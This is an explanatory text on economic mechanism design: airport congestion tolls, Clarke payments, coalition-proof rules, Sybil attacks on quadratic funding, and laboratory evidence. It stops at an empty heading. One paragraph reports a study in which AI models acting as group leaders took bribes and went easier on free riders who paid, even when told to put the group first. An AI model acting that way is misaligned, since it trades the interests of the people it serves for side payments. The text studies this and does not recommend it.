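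The toll for small users would be the full external cost at the optimum, 10 × 20 = 200 a flight. But each airline already bears half of that cost, so a toll of 200 makes it count its own delay twice, and the airlines cut back to 7.1 flights. Total profit is then 1,768, less than with no toll. The correct toll covers only the harm to the other airline's five flights, 5 × 20 = 100, and leads to exactly 10 flights.

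### Cutting flights to lower the rate

An airline cannot manipulate a toll that the authority has fixed at 100. To calculate that figure, though, the authority must know the efficient number of flights, which depends on the margin of 300. An authority that knows only how congestion rises with traffic might instead set each airline's rate by a rule:

rate per flight = the rival's flights × 2*F*.

The authority would apply the rule to the traffic it expects and adjust the rate until the traffic matches. This works if the airlines treat the rate as given. But Brueckner and Verhoef point out that airlines may work out the rule by watching the rate change, or the law may require the authority to publish it.

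Suppose each airline operates five flights, and one cuts to four. Congestion then costs each flight 81 instead of 100. With a fixed toll of 100, the airline's profit would fall from 500 to 4 × (300 − 81 − 100) = 476. Under the rule, the toll also drops to 5 × 2 × 9 = 90, so its profit rises to 4 × (300 − 81 − 90) = 516.

When both airlines reason this way, together they operate 9.3 flights and pay about 86 for each. Each airline keeps 595 instead of 500. The airport loses 206 in revenue, slightly more than the airlines gain, so total profit falls to 1,984. In this example, the manipulated rule still achieves nine tenths of the gain possible from a toll. Manipulation therefore does much less damage here than charging airlines for their own delay.

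Airlines can influence even a fixed toll if the authority relies on them to report their costs, which is the familiar problem of free riding in reports. Brueckner and Verhoef mention this possibility but do not analyse it.

### A charge designed for airlines that know the rule

Brueckner and Verhoef's remedy is to announce the whole rule and choose one that gives the right result when airlines exploit it. Write *c*(*F*) for the congestion cost per flight and *f*₋ᵢ for the rival's flights. An airline already counts its own delay, so its choice will be efficient if each extra flight raises its bill by the harm to the rival, *f*₋ᵢ × *c*′(*F*). Adding up these increases from the airline's first flight onwards gives the total charge:

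*T*ᵢ = *f*₋ᵢ × [*c*(*F*) − *c*(*f*₋ᵢ)].

Airline *i*'s bill is the increase in the rival's congestion cost that it causes by using the airport. If the rival has five flights, airline *i*'s first flight adds 5 × (36 − 25) = 55 to that cost. The next four add 65, 75, 85 and 95, so the bill for five flights is 375. The fixed toll charges 100 per flight, or 500 for five. At five flights, the two bills rise at the same rate, so they lead to the same schedule.

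The charge has the form of a Clarke payment. After paying it, an airline keeps the two airlines' total profit minus what its rival would earn from the same flights with the airport to itself. The airline cannot change the amount subtracted, so it does best by maximizing total profit.

A full Clarke payment would also account for the flights the rival could add if the airline left. In this example, either airline could operate all ten flights alone and earn 2,000, so each would owe 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, its entire profit. Brueckner and Verhoef's charge is much smaller because it holds the rival's schedule fixed. Under their charge, an airline has no dominant strategy, since its best number of flights is ten minus the number its rival operates. Any division of the ten flights is a Nash equilibrium, and every division is equally efficient because the airlines are identical.

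The authority needs to know the congestion cost and the number of flights, but not the margin. If the margin rose to 432, the efficient number of flights would be 12, and the charge would lead the airlines to schedule that many without adjustment. A toll still fixed at 100 would result in 12.9 flights.

Airlines may dislike a bill that depends on a rival's costs. If the airlines are identical, a single rate of *F*²/2 per flight also works. With ten flights in total, the rate is 50, and one more flight raises it by about 10. An airline with five flights that adds another therefore pays 50 for the new flight and about 50 more for its existing five, which gives the correct total of about 100.

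| Charge | Flights | Total profit, with toll revenue | Toll revenue | Airlines keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 1,837 | 0 | 1,837 |
| Fixed toll of 200 | 7.1 | 1,768 | 1,414 | 354 |
| Fixed toll of 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toll rule that airlines manipulate | 9.3 | 1,984 | 794 | 1,190 |
| Increase in the rival's congestion cost | 10 | 2,000 | 750 | 1,250 |
| Single rate of *F*²/2 | 10 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

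Each of these charges leaves the airlines worse off unless they get back some of the revenue in refunds that do not depend on their own flights.

### When the airlines differ

Suppose the efficient schedule gives a large airline seven flights and a small one three, because the large airline serves more valuable routes. An extra flight by the large airline delays its rival's three flights, so it should add 3 × 20 = 60 to the large airline's bill. An extra flight by the small airline delays seven, so it should add 140 to the small airline's bill.

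A single rate *t*(*F*) cannot achieve this in general. An extra flight costs an airline the rate itself plus the change in the rate on all its flights. For the large airline to face the lower cost, the rate would have to fall as traffic grows. Solving

*t* + 7*t*′ = 60 and *t* + 3*t*′ = 140

gives a rate of 200 that falls by 20 with each further flight. If the efficient schedule were instead five flights and three, the same calculation would give a rate of 128, falling by 16. So the rate would have to be higher at ten flights than at eight and yet fall as flights increase. Brueckner and Verhoef show that an authority can draw a straight line that works at one particular optimum, but it would have to know that optimum already.

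Charging each airline based on its rival's congestion cost still works. The large airline pays 3 × (100 − 9) = 273 and the small one pays 7 × (100 − 49) = 357, or 39 and 119 per flight. By the same logic, the correct fixed toll equals the full external cost multiplied by one minus the airline's share of flights. ACCESS Magazine's *Airport Congestion Management* applies this to Atlanta, where Delta operated more than 70% of flights and AirTran around 10%. Delta would pay 30% of the full external cost per flight and AirTran 90%, which the article says may be politically infeasible.

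Tradable slots avoid the problem. The authority issues ten rights to use the airport each hour and lets airlines trade them. Buying a slot no longer changes total congestion, because another airline must give it up. Neither airline then has any self-imposed delay to consider, so a single price is right for both, which in the example is 300 − 100 = 200. Brueckner's *The Economics of Airport Congestion* explains that selling as many slots as airlines want at a fixed price works differently, because each purchase then adds to traffic. But with tradable slots, the authority must choose the right number, and a large airline might be able to manipulate the price. The economist Joseph Daniel also argues that half-hour slots are too crude when moving departures by ten minutes can greatly reduce delays.

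### Paying for the runway, and market power

Tolls on small users exactly pay for a road of the best size if building costs are proportional to capacity and doubling both traffic and capacity leaves delay unchanged. If the airport in the example met these conditions and were the right size, it would cost 2,000, which equals the revenue from ten flights at the full toll of 200. The correct toll for two large airlines would cover only half of that cost, the charge of 375 per airline would cover three eighths, and the single rate would cover a quarter. Brueckner and Verhoef would make up the rest with lump sums that do not depend on the number of flights.

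Large airlines may also limit flights to keep fares high. This offsets some of the excess traffic that the toll is meant to reduce, so the correct toll is smaller. Suppose each further flight lowers fares by 10, and ten flights is still the efficient number. An airline with five flights then loses 50 in fares on them when it adds another, so the correct toll falls from 100 to 50. If each further flight lowered fares by 20, the correct toll would be zero. If it lowered them by more than 20, the authority should pay the airlines to fly more.

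The charge for airlines that know the rule likewise becomes the increase in the rival's congestion cost minus the gain to passengers. With a fall of 10 per flight, that is 375 − 125 = 250 per airline. An airline's profit then moves exactly in line with the total gain to airlines and passengers. Some may object to rewarding an airline for the passengers' gain, but the authority can offset the reward with a lump sum. It could also use separate subsidies on the routes where fares are too high and keep the airport toll for congestion. With two different airlines and *n* routes, that would require 2*n* subsidies and two tolls.

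### Do airlines count their own delay?

The lower toll is right only if airlines take account of (internalize) the delay they cause themselves. If they do, delay should be lower at airports where one airline has most of the flights than at airports with similar traffic split among several. Mayer and Sinai (2003), in *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays*, found this pattern in US domestic flights by major airlines from 1988 to 2000. They also found more delay at hubs, where an airline bunches its flights so that passengers can change planes. Most of the extra delay fell on the hub airline. A toll that ignored the value of these connections could do harm.

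Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, looked instead at when planes take off and land. If a hub airline took into account the delays its flights cause one another, it should spread them out more. Daniel and Harback compared models of airlines that do and don't internalize these delays with minute-by-minute delays at 27 major US airports. Their tests largely rejected internalization.

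Daniel's explanation is that small airlines fill any gap a large one leaves. Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion* reports that this happened at Chicago's O'Hare after the Federal Aviation Administration persuaded United and American to reduce their flights. In the two-airline example, if small competitors with the same costs can enter freely, traffic stays at 17.3 flights whatever the large airline does. Cutting flights would not reduce the large airline's delays, so it has no reason to cut them. The full toll of 200 is then correct for everyone, including the large airline.

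The airport comparison and the schedule study could be compatible, since small competitors may be ready to fill gaps at some airports but not others. Bilotkach and Lakew (2019) call the question "empirically unresolved" but judge that the evidence on balance favours internalization.

Researchers also disagree about how much the answer matters. In *Another Look at Airport Congestion Pricing*, Morrison and Winston (2007) modelled 74 US airports using 2005 data and assumed that airlines do internalize delay. Under that assumption, the correct tolls cover only the harm to other airlines. These tolls produced gains of $2.7 billion a year, compared with $2.5 billion for full tolls. Morrison and Winston therefore favoured full tolls, which would be easier to introduce because they do not charge small airlines more. The correct tolls would also have raised $4.5 billion less revenue.

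This result differs from the two-airline example, in which the full toll was worse than none, because half the delay in that example is self-imposed, while Morrison and Winston's average was 33.1%. With three identical airlines, a third of the delay is self-imposed. Total profit is then 1,610 with no toll and 1,859 with the full toll, which achieves 64% of the possible gain. The full toll becomes safer as airlines' shares shrink, and it does most harm where one or two airlines dominate.

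Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, take the error more seriously. They estimate large gains from congestion pricing whether or not airlines internalize delay, but warn that imposing full tolls on airlines that do internalize it would be "a costly mistake". Their model follows planes through queues over the day, while Morrison and Winston treat each quarter of an hour separately, so their estimates of the cost of a wrong toll may differ.

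### Ride-hailing and automated fleets

A city with a few large robotaxi fleets would have the same problems as an airport. A ride-hailing platform's market power also affects the best congestion charge. In a model of a single platform that sets fares above cost, Gomez Gelvez finds that the best charge on its trips covers only half of their external cost.

Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, study a future in which one operator controls the prices, routes and empty trips of a large robotaxi fleet. The city chooses a target plan for the robotaxis and public transport and, instead of charging a toll, pays each operator just enough that it cannot gain by departing from the plan on its own. They calculate limits on these payments for Manhattan.

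The same method would work for the two airlines. If its rival keeps to five flights, an airline could raise its profit from 1,000 to about 1,093 by operating 6.8 flights, so the authority would have to pay each airline about 93 to operate five. The operators would pay no toll, but someone else would have to fund the payments. The authority would also need to know how much each operator could earn by breaking the plan, which operators would have good reason to exaggerate.

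Individual ride-hailing drivers can respond to a toll differently from a fleet under central control. *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing (2026)* simulates a charge for entering part of a road network. Drivers who ignore congestion may detour around the charged roads, but those who expect the detours to fill up may pay the toll instead. A revenue forecast that leaves out this foresight can therefore be wrong.

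All these charges and payments assume that a fleet operator wants profit. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, consider an operator of automated vehicles that wants as many customers as possible. When travellers differ, the operator's best strategy may be to vary its routes unpredictably from day to day, because it can choose which vehicles take the congested roads. Their abstract does not mention tolls. But a charge that makes profit rise and fall with the total benefit would not necessarily restrain an operator willing to give up profit for market share.

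## Coalitions, side payments and false identities

A large airline can lower its toll by itself, while small users may have to act together to gain a similar advantage. Clarke payments do not prevent users from gaining by acting together, even though nobody can gain by lying alone.

If Dan (−40), Eve (−30) and Flo (+150) report honestly, the town builds the drain and Flo makes a Clarke payment of 70. Suppose Dan and Eve instead agree to report −500 each. The reports then total −850, so the town does not build. Neither Dan nor Eve is pivotal, because the other's −500 alone outweighs Flo's 150, so neither pays, and together they avoid a loss of 70. Flo loses a drain worth 150 to her but saves her payment of 70.

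The pact works only if each lie is big enough to cover for the other.

| Dan and Eve each report | Does the town build? | Each pays | Dan ends with | Eve ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Yes | 0 | −40 | −30 |
| −100 | No | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| −140 | No | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| −500 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pact among all three could be harmless. If Dan reported +100, Flo would no longer be pivotal, and she could give the 70 she saves to Dan and Eve. The town would still build the drain, nobody would be worse off, and no money would leave the group. But Dan and Eve would have to trust Flo to pay them afterwards.

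Choosing a different Groves mechanism does not solve the problem. Bennett and Conn (1977), in *The group incentive properties of mechanisms for the provision of public goods*, and Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, independently proved that no efficient mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy for every coalition as well as every individual. When the town builds, a Groves mechanism pays Eve an amount that includes Dan's report, so Dan can raise her payment by exaggerating. Her adjustment term would have to cancel this effect when the town builds and leave her payment unchanged when it does not. It cannot do both, because the decision depends partly on Eve's report and her adjustment term cannot depend on that report.

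Green and Laffont also show that the town cannot protect itself against coalitions of even one size, such as groups of five, without giving up either efficiency or individual honesty. If the town knows who is colluding, it can treat each coalition as a single person. Dan and Eve would then count as one household with a value of −70 and would have to pay 150 to stop the drain.

### What makes a pact difficult

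Dan and Eve need some idea of what Flo will report. If they each report −200 and she reports 250, the town does not build the drain, but Dan and Eve are both pivotal and each pay 50, which is more than the drain would have cost either of them. Reporting larger losses reduces this risk but makes the lie easier to detect.

They also have to trust each other. If Eve reports −500 but Dan breaks his promise and reports −40, the town still does not build. Dan pays nothing, but Eve pays 110 to avoid a loss of 30. Dan is equally well off whether or not he keeps his promise. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) describes a rule for dividing a budget under which pacts are less stable. Because honesty is each person's only best reply under that rule, at least one member of any dishonest pact would do better by breaking it.

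Members of a coalition may not know one another's true values. *Essays on coalition formation under asymmetric information* (1988) treats a coalition as needing its own incentive-compatible mechanism, since members may lie to each other about how much they stand to gain.

Green and Laffont argue that small pacts also become less worthwhile as the population grows. In their model, the sum of everyone else's reports is normally distributed and spreads out with population size. A coalition's best lie is for each member to report what the project is worth to the whole coalition, but this rarely changes the decision in a large population. They prove that the chance that any coalition smaller than the sixth root of the population (ten people in a population of a million) can gain more than a given amount per member approaches zero as the population grows.

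The proof doesn't account for extreme lies. Suppose the net values of a million people average zero, with a standard deviation of $100. Two neighbours who each value the project at $100 agree to exaggerate their values.

| Each neighbour claims | Average change for each, compared with honesty |
|---|---|
| $200 | Gains 2 cents |
| $50,000 | Loses about $3,500 |
| $1,000,000 | Gains about $50 |

If both neighbours claim $50,000, each has a substantial chance of being pivotal and getting a very large bill. If both claim $1,000,000, the project is practically certain to go ahead, and neither is pivotal because the other's claim would be enough. The theorem therefore needs a limit on what people can report. With a limit of $10,000, the pair could gain no more than 2 cents each, but a hundred such neighbours could each claim $10,000 and gain about $46 each.

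Green and Laffont argue that larger coalitions are hard to sustain because the agreement is costly to enforce, members can free ride within the coalition, and the coalition is easy to infiltrate. These obstacles are plausible for strangers but less so for a trade association that already meets every month.

### Rules that resist coalitions

The expected-externality mechanism divides the cost of each person's payment equally among the others. Safronov (2018), in *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*, proposes that each pair of people settle directly instead. Anyone whose expected benefit rises because of another person's report pays that person the increase, and anyone whose expected benefit falls receives compensation.

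*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) works through an example of such a rule. A project is worth either −6 or 10 to each of three people, with equal probability, so the group should go ahead if at least two people value it at 10. Before anyone reports, each person expects to gain 3. Suppose Kit, Lou and Max report −6, −6 and 10, in that order.

1. Kit's report lowers what Lou and Max each expect from 3 to 2.5, so Kit pays each of them 0.5.
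2. Lou's report stops the project. Kit had expected to lose 1.5 and now loses nothing, so Kit pays Lou 1.5. Max had expected to gain 2.5, so Lou pays Max 2.5.
3. Max's report changes nothing, so nobody pays for it.

The group can average the payments over all orders to treat everyone alike. Suppose the project is really worth −6 to Kit and 10 to Lou, and they agree to both report 10. The table shows their combined gain.

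| Max reports | Expected externality: honest | Expected externality: lying | Pairwise payments: honest | Pairwise payments: lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Kit and Lou gain by lying under the expected-externality mechanism, whatever Max reports, but lose by lying under pairwise payments. With pairwise payments, if Max is honest, he gets 3 on average over his two possible values, whatever the others do. Since the three can gain at most 9 between them on average, Kit and Lou can't expect more than 6, which they already get by being honest.

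With this protection, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, and the planner must know how likely each value is. People's values must be independent and everyone must be indifferent to risk. Csóka notes that the exact result fails under even small departures from independence. The guarantee of 3 is also an average taken before people learn their own values. If Kit already knows that the project is worth −6 to him and the others report 10, he ends up with −4, so he might refuse to take part.

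*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) removes the need to know the probabilities but lowers the payoffs people are guaranteed. For one problem, in which people repeatedly share a single good, its mechanism achieves about 87% of the greatest possible benefit. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, the planner instead sets payments so that its own income never changes, which makes the participants as a group bear the full consequences of their reports.

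### One person under several names

Someone who invents partners doesn't have to trust them. If Flo could register an imaginary lodger with no share of the drain's cost, she could report +150 under both names. Neither would be pivotal, and she would save her Clarke payment of 70. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. (False number plates pose a related problem for tolls.)

Sellers can exploit Clarke payments in the same way. Suppose a supplier can fill an order for $500 and the only rival would charge $600. The Clarke rule pays a winning supplier its bid plus the amount it saves the buyer, so this supplier receives $600. If it instead enters as two firms, bidding $100 and $400 for parts of the order, each firm appears to save the buyer $100. The firms receive $200 and $500, as in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017), and the supplier makes an extra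 $100.

*Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) notes that no such auction can resist every coalition. It aims instead to stop false identities and collusion among bidders who would lose if they bid honestly. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) proves that bidders in one class of auctions never gain by splitting into several identities that all buy or all sell.

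### Quadratic funding

False identities are especially profitable under quadratic funding, a rule for subsidizing donations that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) propose in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. If *n* people give *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ to a project, it receives

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

A sponsor pays the difference between *F* and the total of the gifts. Let *S* be the sum of the square roots. When person *i* gives slightly more, funding rises at the rate of *S*/√*c*ᵢ dollars per dollar given. The person therefore keeps giving until

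MBᵢ(*F*) × *S*/√*c*ᵢ = 1, or MBᵢ(*F*) = √*c*ᵢ/*S*,

where MBᵢ is what another dollar of funding is worth to that person. Adding this up over everyone gives *S*/*S* = 1. Another dollar of funding is therefore worth exactly one dollar to the whole group, as Samuelson's rule requires.

For example, suppose ten people each value another dollar of funding at 10/*F* dollars, where *F* is the project's current funding in dollars. The efficient amount is $100, because at that level another dollar is worth 10 cents to each person and a dollar to the group. With ordinary donations, giving stops at $10, because beyond that another dollar is worth less than a dollar to each donor. Under quadratic funding, each person gives $1 and the project gets (10 × 1)² = $100, of which the sponsor pays $90.

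The derivation assumes that people care only about their own benefit, that each further dollar benefits them less than the last, and that they ignore the cost of the subsidy. It also describes a Nash equilibrium, so people have to know or learn roughly what others will give. Like the simple Groves payments, the rule needs money from outside the group.

To limit the subsidy, Buterin and colleagues suggest giving the project a fraction α of the quadratic amount plus a fraction 1 − α of the total donated. In a large group with α = 0.1, people stop giving when another dollar is still worth about $10 to the group. This is inefficient, but with ordinary donations, a thousand identical donors would stop when another dollar was still worth $1,000 to them as a group.

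### Splitting a gift

Under quadratic funding, a single gift of $100 brings a project $100 and no subsidy. If the donor splits the same $100 equally among 100 false identities, the project receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000. A donor who owns the project can keep the $9,900 subsidy.

Limiting the subsidy makes posing as several people less profitable but does not prevent it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that, with α = 0.1, someone posing as 20 people doubles their money, and that it takes more than ten identities to make a profit. But they count only the quadratic part of the funding. Under their full formula, the project also gets 90% of the gifts, so even two identities are profitable. If each gives $100, the project receives $40 + $180 = $220 in return for $200 in gifts.

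Real donors who collude have a free-rider problem of their own, because they can cheat each other. Buterin and colleagues describe 100 people who each give $1,000 to a project and share the money it receives. Counting only the quadratic part, the project gets $1,000,000 and each member profits by $9,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from contributing.

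The prospect of future rounds can help hold a coalition together even when each member would do better by cheating in a single round. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two project owners who agree to back each other. Suppose each has $100 and, with full subsidies, gives $50 to each project. Both projects receive (2 × √50)² = $200, so each owner gains $100. If one owner instead gives all $100 to their own project, it receives about $291 and that owner gains about $191, while the other project receives only $50.

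### Evidence from funding rounds and votes

The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used quadratic funding since 2018 to distribute sponsors' money to open-source software and other public goods. Each round usually has a fixed pool of $50,000 to $200,000, so when one project gets too much subsidy, other projects get less.

For *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight people who helped run these rounds but did not work for Gitcoin. Six complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects too heavily, and several called it a "popularity contest". One said that projects with many friends could "slightly farm the mechanism" by getting supporters to keep donating.

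Even without fraud, quadratic funding can give a project too much money. Miller and colleagues prove that it overshoots the efficient amount when donors care about one another, although such goodwill would help with ordinary donations. If the ten people in the earlier example valued each other's benefits as much as their own, each would give $10 and the project would receive $1,000, ten times the efficient amount.

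*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the cost of attacking quadratic voting, a related rule under which a person's votes equal the square root of the money or tokens they commit. It uses voting data from online organizations whose members vote with digital tokens. At Uniswap, an attacker with many false identities could match the honest voters' power for an average of $74,900, about 4,000 times less than if votes were proportional to tokens. The same money under one name would buy only 0.38% of that power. At four other organizations, false identities cut the cost by factors of 1,172 to 3,006. These are calculations, not observed attacks. A visible attack might bring out more honest voters, but turnout would have to rise enormously to make up the difference.

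### Defences and their costs

According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), Gitcoin checks identities through its Passport system by asking users for one or more social media accounts and a payment in tokens. This reduces users' privacy and the platform's decentralization. A small fee alone would not be enough to deter false identities, since at $20 each, the 100 identities in the earlier example would cost $2,000 and still bring in a profit of $7,900.

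A fixed list of voters stops false identities more reliably, but it excludes everyone else and does not stop real voters from colluding. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) studies Optimism, a blockchain network that uses such a list to reward past projects. Under quadratic voting, two voters with different favourites could each split their voting credits equally between the two projects. Each project would then get 2 × √½ = √2 times as many votes as it would if each voter had supported only their favourite.

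Organizers can also audit small groups that receive a lot of money. Buterin and colleagues recommend fines much larger than the gain from fraud, because audits will miss some cases. If auditors catch one fraudster in ten, the fine for a fraud that gains $9,900 would have to exceed $99,000 to deter it, which may be impossible to collect from someone using a false name.

Miller and colleagues developed a rule that reduces the subsidy for connected donors. Under ordinary quadratic funding, every pair of donors adds 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) to the subsidy. Their rule instead pairs social groups, and a pair adds to the subsidy only when the project has support from people in the first group but not the second, and from people in the second but not the first.

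| How the donors are connected | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| Four separate people | $12 |
| Two groups of two | $4 |
| One group of four | $0 |

Gitcoin had little information about its donors' social lives, so it grouped them by the projects they gave to. With this grouping, a hundred false identities that support only one project bring it no subsidy. To get around this, an attacker has to give money to other projects as well.

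From late 2023, organizers used the discount, alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding, in 32 of 38 rounds, which gave away around $4 million. All eight people interviewed thought it distributed money better. Their answers are evidence that organizers were satisfied, but they don't measure what the projects were worth. In simulations with 25 donors, the discount came closer to the efficient outcome when donors cared about one another.

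One interviewee objected that the discount penalizes people who independently judge the same projects to be good. Four worried that it weakened the incentive to take part, since an extra donation no longer always attracted a subsidy and projects gained less by advertising.

### Paying the person in charge

So far, we have assumed that whoever runs the mechanism follows its rules. In the token game, the tax of 0.7 removed the gain of 12 from free riding on three full contributors. A player could keep part of that gain by bribing the tax collector with less than 12 not to collect the tax. The other three would lose 24 between them. The person running a mechanism can also cheat without being bribed. In the auction where the top bids were 90 and 70, the auctioneer could raise the winner's payment from 70 to 89 by inventing a bid of 89.

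*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studies bribery in 4,320 games played by AI models. Five players received 10 points in each of 15 rounds and could contribute to a common pot. One of them, the leader, could fine the others. In some games, a scripted player contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Groups of GPT-5.6 Luna players earned 15–19% less with this player than without. When the players could see past contributions, offers to the leader and fines, the loss was 20–26%. For groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 players, the corresponding losses were 3–18% and 18–24%.

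In games without the scripted player or public records, Luna leaders told only to maximize their own earnings fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment and 1.8 if they did. Even Luna leaders told to put the group first fined free riders less if they offered a payment (0.7 points on average, compared with 2.3). Haiku players rarely offered bribes, and Haiku leaders generally did not reward bribes.

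These results may not apply to people. The experiment also had no scripted free rider who offered no bribe, so it cannot show how much of the fall in earnings came from the bribe rather than from having a player who never contributed.

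## Experiments on how people respond to these rules

The payments described so far work if people act in their own interest and can tell which choice is best for them. Experimenters have tested both assumptions in the laboratory. They found that people often contribute even when doing so loses them money, and often misreport when telling the truth would have served them at least as well.

### Giving without a mechanism

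In the token game from the first section, a self-interested player contributes nothing. In typical experiments, people contribute 40–60% of their tokens at first and less as the rounds go on. If all four players contribute half their tokens, each ends with 26, compared with 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. If contributions fall to 2 tokens each, each player ends with 21.2.

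Many players are conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more. If some of them aim to give slightly less than the average, the average falls, and the others give less in response.

These results depend on the design of the game. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey gave players different preferences and saw much more free riding than in games where everyone had similar preferences, and very little decline in contributions over the rounds. Still, a mechanism has to do better than partial cooperation, a higher standard than the zero contributions that theory predicts.

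### Honest reports under Clarke payments

*An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (Tideman, 1983) tested Clarke payments in groups of 10 to 60 people. The procedure took some time but was otherwise easy. Many participants liked that it took account of how strongly people felt, while others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote. The outcome differed from majority rule in about a tenth of cases. These reversals were worth 2.25% of the net benefit of deciding efficiently, while the Clarke payments came to 3.04% of it. If the groups had thrown that money away, they would have done slightly better with an ordinary vote. Tideman expected the payments to be a smaller percentage of the benefit in larger groups.

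Laboratory experimenters can check whether people report their values honestly, which is hard to do outside the laboratory, because they assign each person a value and pay accordingly. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested the pivot mechanism this way with groups of five or ten. They explained the rule and told each person only his or her own value. Fewer than 10% of the reports were honest, according to Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*. Attiyeh and colleagues had not expected such a failure and could not explain it. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"), quote their conclusion: "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

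Better explanations lead more people to report honestly. When Mori and Kawagoe (2001) explained only the rule, 16% of reports were honest. When they also handed out tables showing what each combination of reports would pay, the share rose to 47%.

### Why experience does not teach honesty

Dan's position in the drain example shows one reason. If Eve and Flo report honestly, he gets the same result whether he reports −90 or −40. The truth is safer only because the others might report something else. Mori and Kawagoe point out that in any given situation, some false report does just as well as the truth, which makes it hard for people to see why honesty is best.

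Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) worry that this weakness also creates bad Nash equilibria. They propose a stricter standard called secure implementation, which requires that honesty be a dominant strategy and that every Nash equilibrium give the right outcome.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) tested whether the stricter standard makes a difference. Students in Tokyo and at Purdue University in Indiana played in pairs for eight or ten rounds, with a new partner each round. They saw only payoff tables, so they didn't have to understand the rules behind them. The experiment recorded 180 pairs of choices for each of the two mechanisms.

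One mechanism used Clarke payments for a project worth −6 to one player and 8 to the other. The total value is 2, so the project should go ahead. Each player had 25 possible reports, giving 625 combinations. Of these, 162 are equilibria in which the project goes ahead and 165 are equilibria in which it doesn't. For example, if the players report −15 and 0, nobody pays and there is no project. To get the project approved, the second player would have to report at least 15 and then pay 15 for something worth 8.

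| What the pair chose | Pairs | Project goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| A dominant strategy each | 90 | Yes |
| Another equilibrium with the right decision | 60 | Yes |
| An equilibrium with the wrong decision | 1 | No |
| Not an equilibrium | 29 | No |

The decision was therefore efficient in five sixths of cases, even though only half the pairs played dominant strategies. The bad equilibria hardly ever occurred. In nearly all the inefficient cases, at least one player could have gained by changing their report, so these look like mistakes.

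The two players do better together in the bad equilibrium of −15 and 0 than with honest reports. When both report honestly, the first player loses 6 and the second gains 8 but makes a Clarke payment of 6, so together they end up 4 worse off than without the project. If the payments leave the group, a pair can therefore benefit from the wrong decision.

In the other mechanism, the players chose an amount instead of voting yes or no, and each had a favourite amount. Under the Groves payments, a false report cost a player half the square of the error, whatever the other player reported, so a report that was 4 too high or too low cost 8. This mechanism had only one equilibrium, and 81% of pairs played it.

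A town might be able to use such payments to choose the height of a levee, but not to decide whether to build one. Saijo and Yamato report that no efficient mechanism meets the stricter standard when the list of projects is limited and people may value them in any way.

Healy's *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* compared five mechanisms. Participants in groups of five chose from a continuous range of amounts, and each knew only their own preferences. According to Homma and colleagues' summary, Clarke-type payments were the most efficient, ahead of voluntary contributions, a proportional tax and the Groves–Ledyard mechanism.

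### Clarke payments against voluntary offers

Homma and colleagues compared Clarke payments with an assurance contract, a much simpler rule under which each person offered a sum and got it back if the total fell short of the project's cost. Two people could build a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one and 13 to the other. Eighty students in Tokyo, half of them under each rule, played for 20 rounds using payoff tables that showed both players' earnings.

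With voluntary offers, the project went ahead in 316 of 400 cases. In 313 of those cases, the players offered 8 and 12, and each gained 1. With Clarke payments and equal cost shares of 10, the project went ahead in at least 370 of 400 cases. But the player who valued the project at 9 lost 1 each time it went ahead, and the other player usually had to make a Clarke payment.

The first player could change that payment at no personal cost. The table assumes that the second player reports honestly.

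| First player reports | Second player's Clarke payment | Pair's total gain | Times chosen, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 224 |
| 9 (honest) | 1 | 1 | 72 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 70 |

The most common report wiped out the pair's entire gain. Overall, pairs kept about 49 percentage points less of the possible gain under Clarke payments than under voluntary offers. In the later published version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, Clarke payments no longer have a significant advantage even in how often the decision was right.

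This was a favourable test for voluntary offers, because the participants knew each other's values. Two people who know that the project is worth 9 to one of them and 13 to the other can work out a fair split. The case for Clarke payments is strongest when values are private, and Homma and colleagues accept that the ranking might then change.

### Making the best choice easy to see

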